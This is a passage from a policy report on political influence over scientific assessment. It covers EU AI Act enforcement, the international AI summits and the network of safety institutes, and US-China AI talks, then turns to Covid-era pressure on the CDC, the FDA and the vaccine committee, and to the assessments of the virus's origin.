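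The Commission's treatment of Mistral, a French company that makes general-purpose models, would be a better test. Soares reports that Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But the Commission has not published a full list of who received the security questions, so outsiders cannot check whether it asked Mistral what it asked OpenAI. It could publish the names and the standard questions without revealing any trade secrets.

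The follow-up questions in November show unequal treatment, though not by nationality. In October Virkkunen had also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta, but the Commission confirmed sending further questions only to OpenAI and Anthropic. All four companies are American or American-owned. The Commission may have a good reason, such as more serious break-ins, but it has not given one.

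The US government can also prevent the AI Office from testing a model. The June export controls on Fable 5 would have covered the office's staff. Virkkunen replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk". If similar controls returned now, a company could receive an EU order to open its model to testers and an American order not to.

### The Omnibus delays

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The start date for rules on "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, it moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

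Political pressure for lighter rules came from the Trump administration, which opposed Europe's digital laws, and from the Commission, which wanted faster growth in AI. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026) describes Virkkunen as trying to boost competitiveness while keeping some of the world's toughest technology rules. Postponing costly duties is an obvious way to do both for a while, and it helps European businesses as well as American ones.

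But the authorities were also unready. Some organisations that use high-risk AI must assess its effect on fundamental rights, using a template from the AI Office. The office was still collecting comments on a draft in November 2026, three months after the original deadline for the rules. In August the Commission was still reminding national governments that enforcement depended on them to appoint authorities and give those authorities enough resources. Even a government under no pressure might have postponed duties that companies did not yet know how to fulfil.

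The delays probably had both political and practical causes, but the Omnibus's terms do not suggest a concession to American model developers. Enforcement against general-purpose models still began on schedule and led to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Omnibus also added a ban, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, the kinds of content that prompted the Grok investigation.

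The EU could postpone the model rules in the same way if enforcing them harmed trade too much. The European Parliament and the national governments would have to agree, so the change would at least be public. The Commission could get much the same result quietly by requesting information from developers but never evaluating their models.

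## Summits, the network of institutes and shared risk reports

No international body has the EU AI Office's power to order a company to submit its model for testing. Governments that want to act together on AI risk have instead signed summit declarations, linked their testing bodies in a network and asked scientists for joint reports on the evidence. Each declaration since 2024 has included less about danger, but much of the technical work has continued.

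### Four summits

| Summit | What the signatories agreed about safety | Who signed | Who held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU | None of the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers would work on thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI should be "safe", among other qualities | About 60 countries | The United States and Britain |
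| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI helps people to trust and benefit from it | 86 countries and two organisations at first | None of the leading AI powers |

The governments at Bletchley were most worried about hacking, biotechnology and disinformation, though they also mentioned bias and privacy. The United States, China and India all signed the declaration. In Seoul, ministers were more specific. They counted a model as a severe risk if it gave meaningful help to someone making a chemical or biological weapon, or if it could evade human oversight. They promised to work on thresholds for such risks in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign their statement.

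The thresholds do not appear in the Paris statement, which is mostly about access to AI, jobs, competition and energy use. China and India signed it. Britain was one of two countries that refused, partly because it thought the statement had too little about risk and left out harder questions about national security.

The American objection was different. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He said this did not mean dropping every safety concern. He also argued that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. David Sacks later made much the same charge against Anthropic. Vance's question is fair and gives governments a reason to test the company's claims, but he did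 not propose any tests.

A year later the United States signed the summit declaration in New Delhi, as did China and Russia. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. More governments signed later, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91 countries and organisations.

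The lack of obligations cannot fully explain why Washington signed, because the Paris statement was not binding either, but the emphasis had also changed. MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026) describes a shift towards voluntary safety measures and faster innovation, and NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026) reports a strong emphasis on national sovereignty. Both suit the American administration, which totally rejected global governance of AI, according to a statement in New Delhi by Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation.

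Between Bletchley in 2023 and New Delhi in 2026, the number of countries signing the summit declaration roughly tripled, and the warning of catastrophe was dropped. Governments went from treating safety as a reason for caution to treating it mainly as a way to get people to use AI. The New Delhi signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and economic benefit.

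### India's case for access first

New Delhi was the first of these summits held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). India wanted it to focus on sharing the benefits of AI. The declaration aims for all countries to be able to build and use AI "for the benefit of their citizens", according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026).

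This stems from a suspicion that warnings about AI protect the lead of rich countries. The countries that already have frontier models decide what counts as dangerous. If they require licences, restrict open-weight models or limit exports, latecomers bear much of the burden and the leaders stay ahead. India has long made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It refuses to sign because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons but forbids them to everyone else.

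Four months after the summit, the Fable 5 controls barred every foreign national from two leading models, which gave this suspicion some support. A government in Delhi or Nairobi could reasonably conclude that its access to AI depends on American politics.

However, a warning can serve the interests of rich countries and still be true. A country with weak cyber defences has more to lose from a model that can break into hospitals and power grids. The newsletter article *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) praised the summit for moving on from "theoretical hazards", but two months later Anthropic's first Mythos model made the danger of hacking much more concrete. Poorer countries would have less need to trust American or British warnings if they had their own testers.

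India announced a safety institute in January 2025, organised as a group of universities and research centres instead of a single government laboratory. Its early projects covered subjects such as bias, deepfakes and privacy, which are closer to UK AISI's original remit than to its present one. India also signed the warnings at Bletchley and Seoul, which suggests that it accepts the possibility of severe risk but has different priorities.

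### The network of institutes

Testing bodies and government offices from nine countries and the EU set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members. The network's mission statement describes its members as technical organisations that aim "to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They compare testing methods, run joint tests and write guidance, but the network cannot make a company hand over a model.

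In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to the network's "evolving priorities" and the need for measurement to keep up with the technology.

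That explanation is plausible, because the network mostly does measurement, but it doesn't explain why the network dropped "safety" from its name. Britain and the United States had both removed the word from the names of their own institutes earlier that year, and the old title would have been awkward for an American delegation whose minister associated AI safety with censorship. No public document shows that the US government asked for the change. It may have been a small concession to keep the United States in the network.

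The joint tests have been more useful for learning about testing than about particular models. In the first, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the results, and so could the techniques hosts use to run a model more cheaply. Two honest laboratories can therefore get different scores from nominally the same model.

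In a second exercise, the testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others. The testers also had another AI model grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers. The differences between languages matter for India's argument, because a model that passes in English may not be safe for the people the New Delhi declaration was supposed to help.

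The third exercise, in 2025, was on AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and hacking. Every member except the United States took part. The participants focused on methodological problems and did not try to rank the models.

These findings should make readers slower to suspect politics when two governments' scores differ. A gap as small as the one between CAISI's own hacking score for GLM-5.2 and its joint score with UK AISI needs no political explanation. A large gap would be more suspicious if it remained after both sides used the same prompts, tools and scoring. Testers should therefore publish those settings even when they must keep the questions secret.

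The network kept working under its new name. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members met in Seoul to continue their work on good testing practice, and NIST announced the resulting list of practices and open questions on its website. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 also came out during the reported halt to CAISI's publications.

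Cooperation on results has narrowed more than cooperation on methods. The joint British and American reports of 2024 covered American models, but the only joint report since then covers a Chinese model. The White House's attempt in September 2026 to delay British access to new American models could have narrowed cooperation on results further, and a shared guide to good testing is of limited use to an institute without access to the model.

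### Two attempts at a common account of the risks

Governments have also tried to agree on the evidence before arguing about policy. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel in 2025. Both review existing research rather than test models.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
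|---|---|---|
| Subject | Abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI |
| Who chooses the experts | The chair chooses the writers, and governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who controls the text | The writers, after comments from the advisers | The panel, under procedures it sets for itself |
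| American position | Supported the first full edition but not the second | Voted against appointing the members |

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, chairs the International AI Safety Report, to which about 100 experts contribute. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate representatives who comment on the drafts, but the writers decide the final text. Governments therefore cannot remove sentences they dislike, whereas they can in the summaries of the UN's climate reports. The British testing body provides the secretariat, so the British government has a larger part in the work than other governments, but it does not control the conclusions.

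The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, days before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, told Time magazine that the United States had commented on drafts of the second edition but declined to back the final version. China, Britain and the EU backed it. The American refusal does not weaken the report's evidence, but it allows American officials who want to dismiss the report to say that Washington never endorsed it.

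The dispute over the UN panel was more public. The General Assembly had created the panel without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote to appoint its members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

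According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide "economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". She framed the issue in these strategic terms before the panel had written anything. The panel's task is to summarise research once a year, and it has no power to regulate.

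Ukraine's objection was narrower and easier to check. Its representative supported the panel but said Russia's nominee had close links to Russian state institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. A declaration of interests could settle such a complaint, but no change of members would have satisfied the United States.

The selection was at least competitive. Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote* says the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after reviews by three UN bodies. They serve in a personal capacity for three years. Britain's representative urged them to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. This was good advice, because members from so many countries will probably disagree, and outsiders will want to know whether they resolved a dispute by looking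 at the evidence or by bargaining.

The UN panel has the wider membership and the stronger claim to speak for poorer countries. Uruguay, speaking for a bloc of developing countries and China, asked for rules that guarantee "the fair inclusion of developing countries". China's representative wanted the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own expertise) as a "core issue". The International AI Safety Report has a narrower subject and is likely to be more useful to someone deciding which dangerous abilities to test for. If the UN panel has to cover every benefit and risk of AI in each report, it may have little room for the details of testing.

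### Washington and Beijing

China signed the Bletchley Declaration and backed Bengio's report, but it has never belonged to the network of institutes, so it has had no regular forum for comparing tests with the United States. In May 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing that their governments would start talks on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

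The two sides held their first exchange in the United States in September, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called it candid and constructive. At the end of Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was set for November.

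The United States and China announced their AI dialogue under different names. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are otherwise almost the same. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, and it kept writing "artificial intelligence".

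The dispute is mostly about the words Trump prefers, and it did not stop the agreement. But vague terms could cause trouble later, because the two governments need to know which events they have promised to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

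*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, also proposed that the two sides first agree on a definition of severe risk, then decide which incidents to report and how quickly. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He suggested that existing AI safety institutions could supply the technical staff. That would give the American testing body and its Chinese counterparts a practical reason to talk, though China would have to decide which of its several institutes to send.

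Testing itself came onto the agenda in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China had objected.

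Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But neither side put this in writing, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That makes it hard to hold either side to the agreement. At the same summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. This is compatible with the agreement, since he may be willing to make a deal with Xi that he would refuse to make at the UN.

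The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the China-US AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place, or what the two governments have told each other about their tests. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system.

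Testing methods would be the easiest place to start cooperating. The network's members kept comparing methods while their governments disagreed over declarations, because no member had to accept another country's verdict on its own models. China and the United States could run the same public tests on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 and compare the scores without giving away secrets. Neither would want to share its best techniques for getting a model to attack a computer network, since those would help the other side's hackers as much as its testers.

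## Covid-19: health agencies and the search for the virus's origin

No public document shows an official ordering an AI testing body to change a finding, but documents of that kind exist for Covid-19. Congressional investigators, a federal court and the intelligence agencies have released emails, interviews and assessments that show how politicians and their appointees treated scientific findings during and after the pandemic. The pressure on American health agencies was mainly partisan. The dispute over the virus's origin also divided Americans, but it was mainly strategic because it set the United States against China.

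### The CDC's weekly reports

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, publishes a scientific bulletin called the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*. Before the pandemic, nobody outside the CDC helped edit it. Anne Schuchat, then the agency's second-in-command, called this a "firewall" between the editors and political appointees. In October 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House panel with a Democratic majority, described how that separation broke down.

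On 25 February 2020 Nancy Messonnier, who directed the CDC's centre for respiratory diseases, correctly warned reporters that the virus would spread in the United States and that the disruption to everyday life might be severe. Share prices fell and President Trump was angry. The next day the CDC identified the first American infection with no link to travel, and the White House began sending media requests about the virus to the vice president's office for approval. The CDC's telephone briefings soon stopped and did not resume until mid-June.

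The bulletin came under pressure in May, after it published an article by Schuchat about the government's early response. Officials had wanted the article to conclude that the government had done everything it could, but the article did not say that. Two senior CDC staff later told the panel that Health Secretary Alex Azar had threatened to take over approval of the bulletin "if the CDC would not get in line". The CDC then began sending summaries of forthcoming articles to political appointees, including Michael Caputo, a Trump ally who ran the health department's public affairs, and his adviser Paul Alexander.

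By the panel's count, appointees tried to alter, rebut or delay at least 19 CDC reports and succeeded with at least five. The table gives four examples.

| CDC report, 2020 | What appointees did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Alert about a dangerous inflammatory syndrome in children | Proposed edits that played down the link with Covid | It came out a day late |
| Rise in prescriptions of the drug hydroxychloroquine | Discussed "shelving" it and drafted a rebuttal | Planned for 30 June, it came out on 4 September |
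| Outbreak at a summer camp in Georgia | Criticised the summary and drafted an opinion piece against the findings | The CDC rewrote the first sentence, took out a mention of schools and published two days late |
| Outbreak that began with a 13-year-old | Suggested a different title | The CDC changed the title |

On 8 August Alexander demanded "an immediate stop" to the whole bulletin unless he could read and adjust each article first. The CDC ignored him. One of its editors told the panel that her superior had told her to delete the email, and that she understood the order came from the CDC's director, Robert Redfield. Redfield denied it and said he had only told staff to ignore Alexander. The health department said another editor's copy had been archived, according to Alonso-Zaldivar's *House panel alleges Trump officials attacked CDC reports about coronavirus spread*. The CDC took Alexander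 off its mailing list on 11 September, two days after a Politico reporter asked the department about him, and he left his job within a week.

The panel's report is a partisan document. It came out shortly before the 2022 midterm elections and uses words such as "brazenly" about the other party. But its main evidence is the appointees' own emails. In them, Alexander boasted of two cases where the CDC adjusted its wording after his inquiries, which he called a "small victory". Redfield, a Trump administration appointee, confirmed that he found the emails inappropriate and wanted Alexander gone.

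CDC staff told the panel that the bulletin had kept its scientific integrity. That is believable, because appointees are known only to have delayed reports and changed wording, and nobody has shown that they got the CDC to change its data. But the delays still mattered, because doctors had to wait more than two months for an official account of how widely their colleagues were prescribing a drug of unproven value. An order to hold a report, like the one CAISI reportedly received in 2026, can do this kind of damage even if the science in the report is unchanged.

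### Hydroxychloroquine

Hydroxychloroquine, the malaria drug in that delayed report, had already put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a difficult position. Trump repeatedly promoted it as a treatment for Covid. On 28 March 2020 the FDA gave it an emergency authorisation for certain hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial.

The legal test for an emergency use authorisation is much weaker than the test for ordinary approval. The FDA needs only to find it "reasonable to believe" that a product may be effective, according to JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020). Legislators deliberately made the test weak because a regulator cannot wait for conclusive trials in an emergency.

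On 15 June the FDA withdrew the authorisation because it had concluded that the drug was unlikely to work against Covid and that the risks, including heart problems, outweighed any benefit. The Nation (Thailand)'s *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reported that critics had attacked the original decision for putting politics ahead of science.

The reversal doesn't prove the critics right, because a drug can look promising in March and turn out to be useless by June without anyone having acted improperly. Some better evidence of pressure comes from inside the government. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which develops and buys emergency medicines, asked the FDA for the authorisation and later for its withdrawal. The Associated Press's *US revokes emergency use of malaria drugs vs. coronavirus* (2020) reported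 that BARDA's former head, Rick Bright, was trying to get his post back after the government had moved him to another agency. He had objected, among other things, that some imported doses came from factories in India and Pakistan that the FDA had not inspected. The FDA replied that it had sampled and tested the drugs.

The appointees Caputo and Alexander kept championing the drug after the FDA withdrew its authorisation in June, and the rebuttal that Caputo's office drafted in July called it a "miracle cure". They treated the drug as the president's cause even after a negative finding from their own government.

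### The vaccine committee

In 2020 appointees tried to change what government scientists wrote, and in 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a long-standing critic of vaccines, replaced the people who gave the advice.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices consists of outside experts who recommend which vaccines Americans should get and when. The CDC's director is supposed to consider its advice before deciding, and many insurers and some states base their coverage on that decision. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members. He called the committee a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", although its members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail, according to Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026) in *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy*. He appointed replacements within about two days and without the usual vetting,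 according to *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* by Your Local Epidemiologist, a newsletter that openly sides with the doctors who sued him.

A financial conflict is a proper reason to remove an adviser, but Kennedy would have needed to check each member for one. Removing all of them at once suggests that he objected to the committee's conclusions.

In August 2025 the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she took office. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded that she approve the new advisers' recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists without cause. Kennedy has denied telling her to accept recommendations regardless of the evidence. If her account is right, the demand for advance approval was a clearer case of politicisation than the change of committee, because a promise to accept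 advice before hearing it makes the evidence irrelevant.

The new committee voted to end the recommendation that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and to weaken the one for Covid vaccines. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 16 to 10 without consulting the committee. The government argued in court that the committee was "purely advisory" and that the United States recommended far more vaccines than comparable countries. According to NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026), its lawyers also attributed the changes to different interpretations of the data.

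By then, medical societies and states had begun to issue their own advice. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccine schedule, which recommended Covid vaccines for all children aged six to 23 months. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to make joint recommendations, and several north-eastern states did something similar. Parents in different states could therefore get different official advice based on the same studies.

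The paediatricians and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 a federal judge, Brian Murphy, suspended the new schedule, the committee's votes and the appointments of 13 members. He relied on two laws. One requires federal advisory committees to be fairly balanced, and Murphy found that only six of the 15 members had meaningful experience of vaccines, "even under the most generous reading". The other bars agencies from acting arbitrarily, and he held that the government had departed from its long-established scientific process without good reason.

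The best argument in Kennedy's defence comes from Robert Malone, one of his appointees. *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, by Glasspool Malone and Malone, points out that President Biden's environment chief removed all the members of two scientific advisory committees in 2021, and that a court rejected a challenge from advisers he had removed. Kennedy was therefore not the first to replace a whole committee, but the precedent supports only the power to do so and doesn't show that the people he chose were qualified.

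The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, some of the appeal judges doubted that Murphy had explained his legal authority for blocking the appointments, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). By the end of that month, the health department was seeking nominations for another set of members, tdefender reported in *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags*. Children's Health Defense, a vaccine-critical group that Kennedy used to chair, publishes tdefender.

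The committee had not met since December 2025 because of a dispute over who should sit on it, and patients were starting to feel the effects. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* described a 63-year-old man with asthma who paid $40 for a flu vaccine that the FDA had approved in August 2026. His insurer said it did not cover the vaccine because the committee had not recommended it. If the committee makes no recommendation before January 2027, some insurers may not have to cover the vaccine until 2029.

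The paediatricians could sue under the law on advisory committees. That law would not have helped anyone who objected when the White House reportedly forced out Collin Burns as director of CAISI, because CAISI is a government office with its own staff, not a committee of outside advisers.

### Who stopped trusting the agencies, and why

Pollsters who repeated the same questions during 2020 found that trust in the CDC fell much further among Republicans than among Democrats, even though a Republican was president. After Kennedy took over the health department in 2025, trust in the CDC fell among Democrats.

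Democrats' loss of trust in 2025 could mean that they judge an agency by the politicians in charge of it, or that they noticed the agency had replaced its experts. The first explanation fits the Republican decline of 2020 badly, since their own party ran the government. That decline fits better with Republicans following Trump when he contradicted the CDC's scientists. But lockdowns, school closures and changes of advice came in the same months, and Republicans may have disliked those for their own reasons. Polls show when trust fell and in which party, but they cannot separate causes that occurred at the same time, so researchers also run experiments on how party endorsements affect trust in a vaccine.

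The Select Subcommittee concluded that Trump's appointees had "fundamentally undermined Americans' trust in public health". It supported this by quoting a CDC official who said that losing credibility makes it harder to persuade people to take difficult steps. He is probably right, but his remark doesn't show how much trust the appointees destroyed.

Kennedy took office promising to restore trust. Reason's *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy* (2026) declared that he had failed, citing a March 2026 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. Only about four in ten Americans were confident that he was giving the public trustworthy health information, while 77% trusted the American Academy of Pediatrics. The gap helps to explain why the academy could publish a rival vaccine schedule and expect parents to follow it. But one poll cannot show whether trust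 has risen or fallen under Kennedy, and people may distrust him while still trusting the agencies he oversees, or the reverse.

The agencies caused some of the damage themselves. In February 2020 the surgeon general told the public that masks did not protect them, and in early April the CDC recommended masks for everyone. Officials had a good reason for the first advice, a shortage of masks in hospitals, but they gave the public a bad one. In March 2021 the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus". The agency qualified her statement within days, and that summer it reported in its bulletin an outbreak in Massachusetts in which most of those infected were vaccinated. Walensky admitted in 2022 that the CDC's performance had not reliably met expectations.

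The vaccines greatly reduced the risk of severe illness, so an honest statement would still have favoured vaccination. Scientists should change their advice when the evidence changes, but these officials had claimed more certainty than they had, so the change looked like incompetence or a lie.

Bolsen and Druckman's account of politicisation suggests that officials avoid admitting doubt because they expect opponents to seize on it. This tactic fails when events expose the doubt anyway, because opponents can then attack the officials' honesty as well as their science. People who had already heard the president dismiss the CDC's experts were probably quick to believe the worst about the agencies' mistakes, so the mistakes and the political attacks reinforced each other.

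### A search that depended on China

The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a market that sold live wild animals and a laboratory, the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that studied bat coronaviruses. Either could have been the source of the virus, and almost all the evidence that might settle the question was in China.

The World Health Organization (WHO), a UN agency, cannot enter a country or demand documents without that government's consent. In 2020 its member states asked it to look for the source of the virus, and a mission of 17 Chinese and 17 foreign experts visited Wuhan in January and February 2021. The Chinese side had done most of the underlying research. The foreign experts asked for the raw records of 174 early patients but received only a summary.

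The mission's report of March 2021 rated infection through an intermediate animal "likely to very likely", direct infection from bats "possible to likely", imported frozen food "possible" and a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". The last judgement was much too strong for the evidence. The mission had not audited any laboratory, and WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said on the day of publication that the mission had not assessed the possibility of a laboratory accident extensively enough.

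Tedros then set up a standing group of 27 independent experts. They met 52 times in various forms and delivered their conclusions in WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). They treated the two animal routes as one explanation and added deliberate manipulation, which again made four:

- **Spread from animals.** Most of the published evidence supports this, and the Wuhan market played a significant part in the early spread. But no one has found the infected animal. The closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source.
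- **A laboratory accident.** The group could neither rule this out nor prove it, because it had no staff health records or safety documents from the Wuhan laboratories.
- **Imported frozen food.** No new evidence had appeared in favour of it since 2022.
- **Deliberate manipulation followed by an accident.** The group found no scientific evidence that favoured this, since similar mutations also occur in nature.

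The experts called an animal origin the "best supported hypothesis" on the available data, but called the question as a whole inconclusive. This was far more careful than the 2021 ranking. Global Issues' *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025) reported wide criticism that the group had added little. That describes the result fairly, but the group could hardly have said more without guessing.

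Which explanation is "best supported" also depends on what evidence scientists can examine. Those outside China could study the virus's genome and the genetic data that Chinese researchers had shared from market samples, but not the laboratories' records. An animal origin would therefore have gathered more published support even if the two explanations had been equally likely at the start. The experts allowed for this by saying that they could not assess the laboratory explanation, but a reader who sees only the headline may think they had tested and rejected it.

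China's refusal to hand over the laboratory records is weak evidence of a laboratory accident. According to WHO (2025), China also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, which might have supported an animal origin. A government that withholds nearly everything would probably have withheld the laboratory records whether or not there had been an accident. To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader might put the chance of an accident at 30%. If Beijing would withhold the records 95% of the time after an accident and 85% of the time without one, its refusal should raise that estimate only to about 32%. If a normally open government would also refuse 95% of the time after an accident, but only 20% of the time without one, its refusal should raise the estimate to about 67%.

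The group asked Germany and the United States for information too, including the data behind their governments' own reports, but, as with China, did not receive everything it needed. It had no raw data from any source. Politics also affected the authorship. The Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth expert resigned two weeks before publication and had his name left off as well.

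### American assessments and their confidence levels

While WHO's experts waited for data, American intelligence agencies reached conclusions of their own and disagreed with one another.

| Date made public | Agency | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | National Intelligence Council and four agencies | Natural | Low |
| August 2021 | FBI (named later) | Laboratory | Moderate |
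| February 2023 | Department of Energy, previously undecided | Laboratory | Low |
| January 2025 | CIA, previously undecided | Laboratory | Low |

In these assessments, "confidence" describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the conclusion. Low confidence generally means that the information is scant, questionable or fragmentary. An agency that moves from "undecided" to "laboratory, low confidence" may have changed its mind only slightly. Newspaper headlines usually gave the conclusion more prominence than the confidence level, so each shift sounded like a discovery.

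The CIA's case also shows the difference between making a finding and using it. The agency had carried out its review under the Biden administration and had no new intelligence. Trump's CIA director, John Ratcliffe, who had long favoured the laboratory explanation, published the result within days of taking office. Ratcliffe chose when to publish it, but there is no sign that he wrote the conclusion.

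The June 2026 release went further. Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, declassified documents and accused Anthony Fauci, who had led the government's infectious disease institute, of lying to Congress under oath in 2024. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers. In *Press Releases 2026* (ODNI, 2026), her office described research at the Wuhan institute as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak", without giving a confidence level. Çebi Demir (2026) noted in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that the agencies themselves had still not reached a definitive conclusion.

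One of the documents was a May 2020 assessment from Lawrence Livermore, a government laboratory. Its title in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) says that the conditions for modifying the virus were "present" at the Wuhan institute. That is a reason to investigate the institute, but it doesn't show that anyone there made or released the virus. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* agreed that the assessment explained why experts had taken a leak seriously so early, but judged that the press release went further than the documents appeared to. That criticism carries extra weight because the group has spent years suing agencies for records about a possible leak and might have been expected to welcome the release.

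The same documents contain some evidence against the officials of 2021. Gabbard's office alleged that Fauci had joined discussions of the intelligence reviews. His institute had funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, so it would have been a conflict of interest for him to help choose or advise the reviewers, whether or not he affected the result. Emails in ODNI (2026) show that officials picking outside reviewers for the 2021 assessment dropped James Clapper, a former intelligence director, because he was "too politically 'hot'", and also ruled out Fauci. They did consider politics, but apparently to find reviewers both parties might believe.

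### What each government did with the doubt

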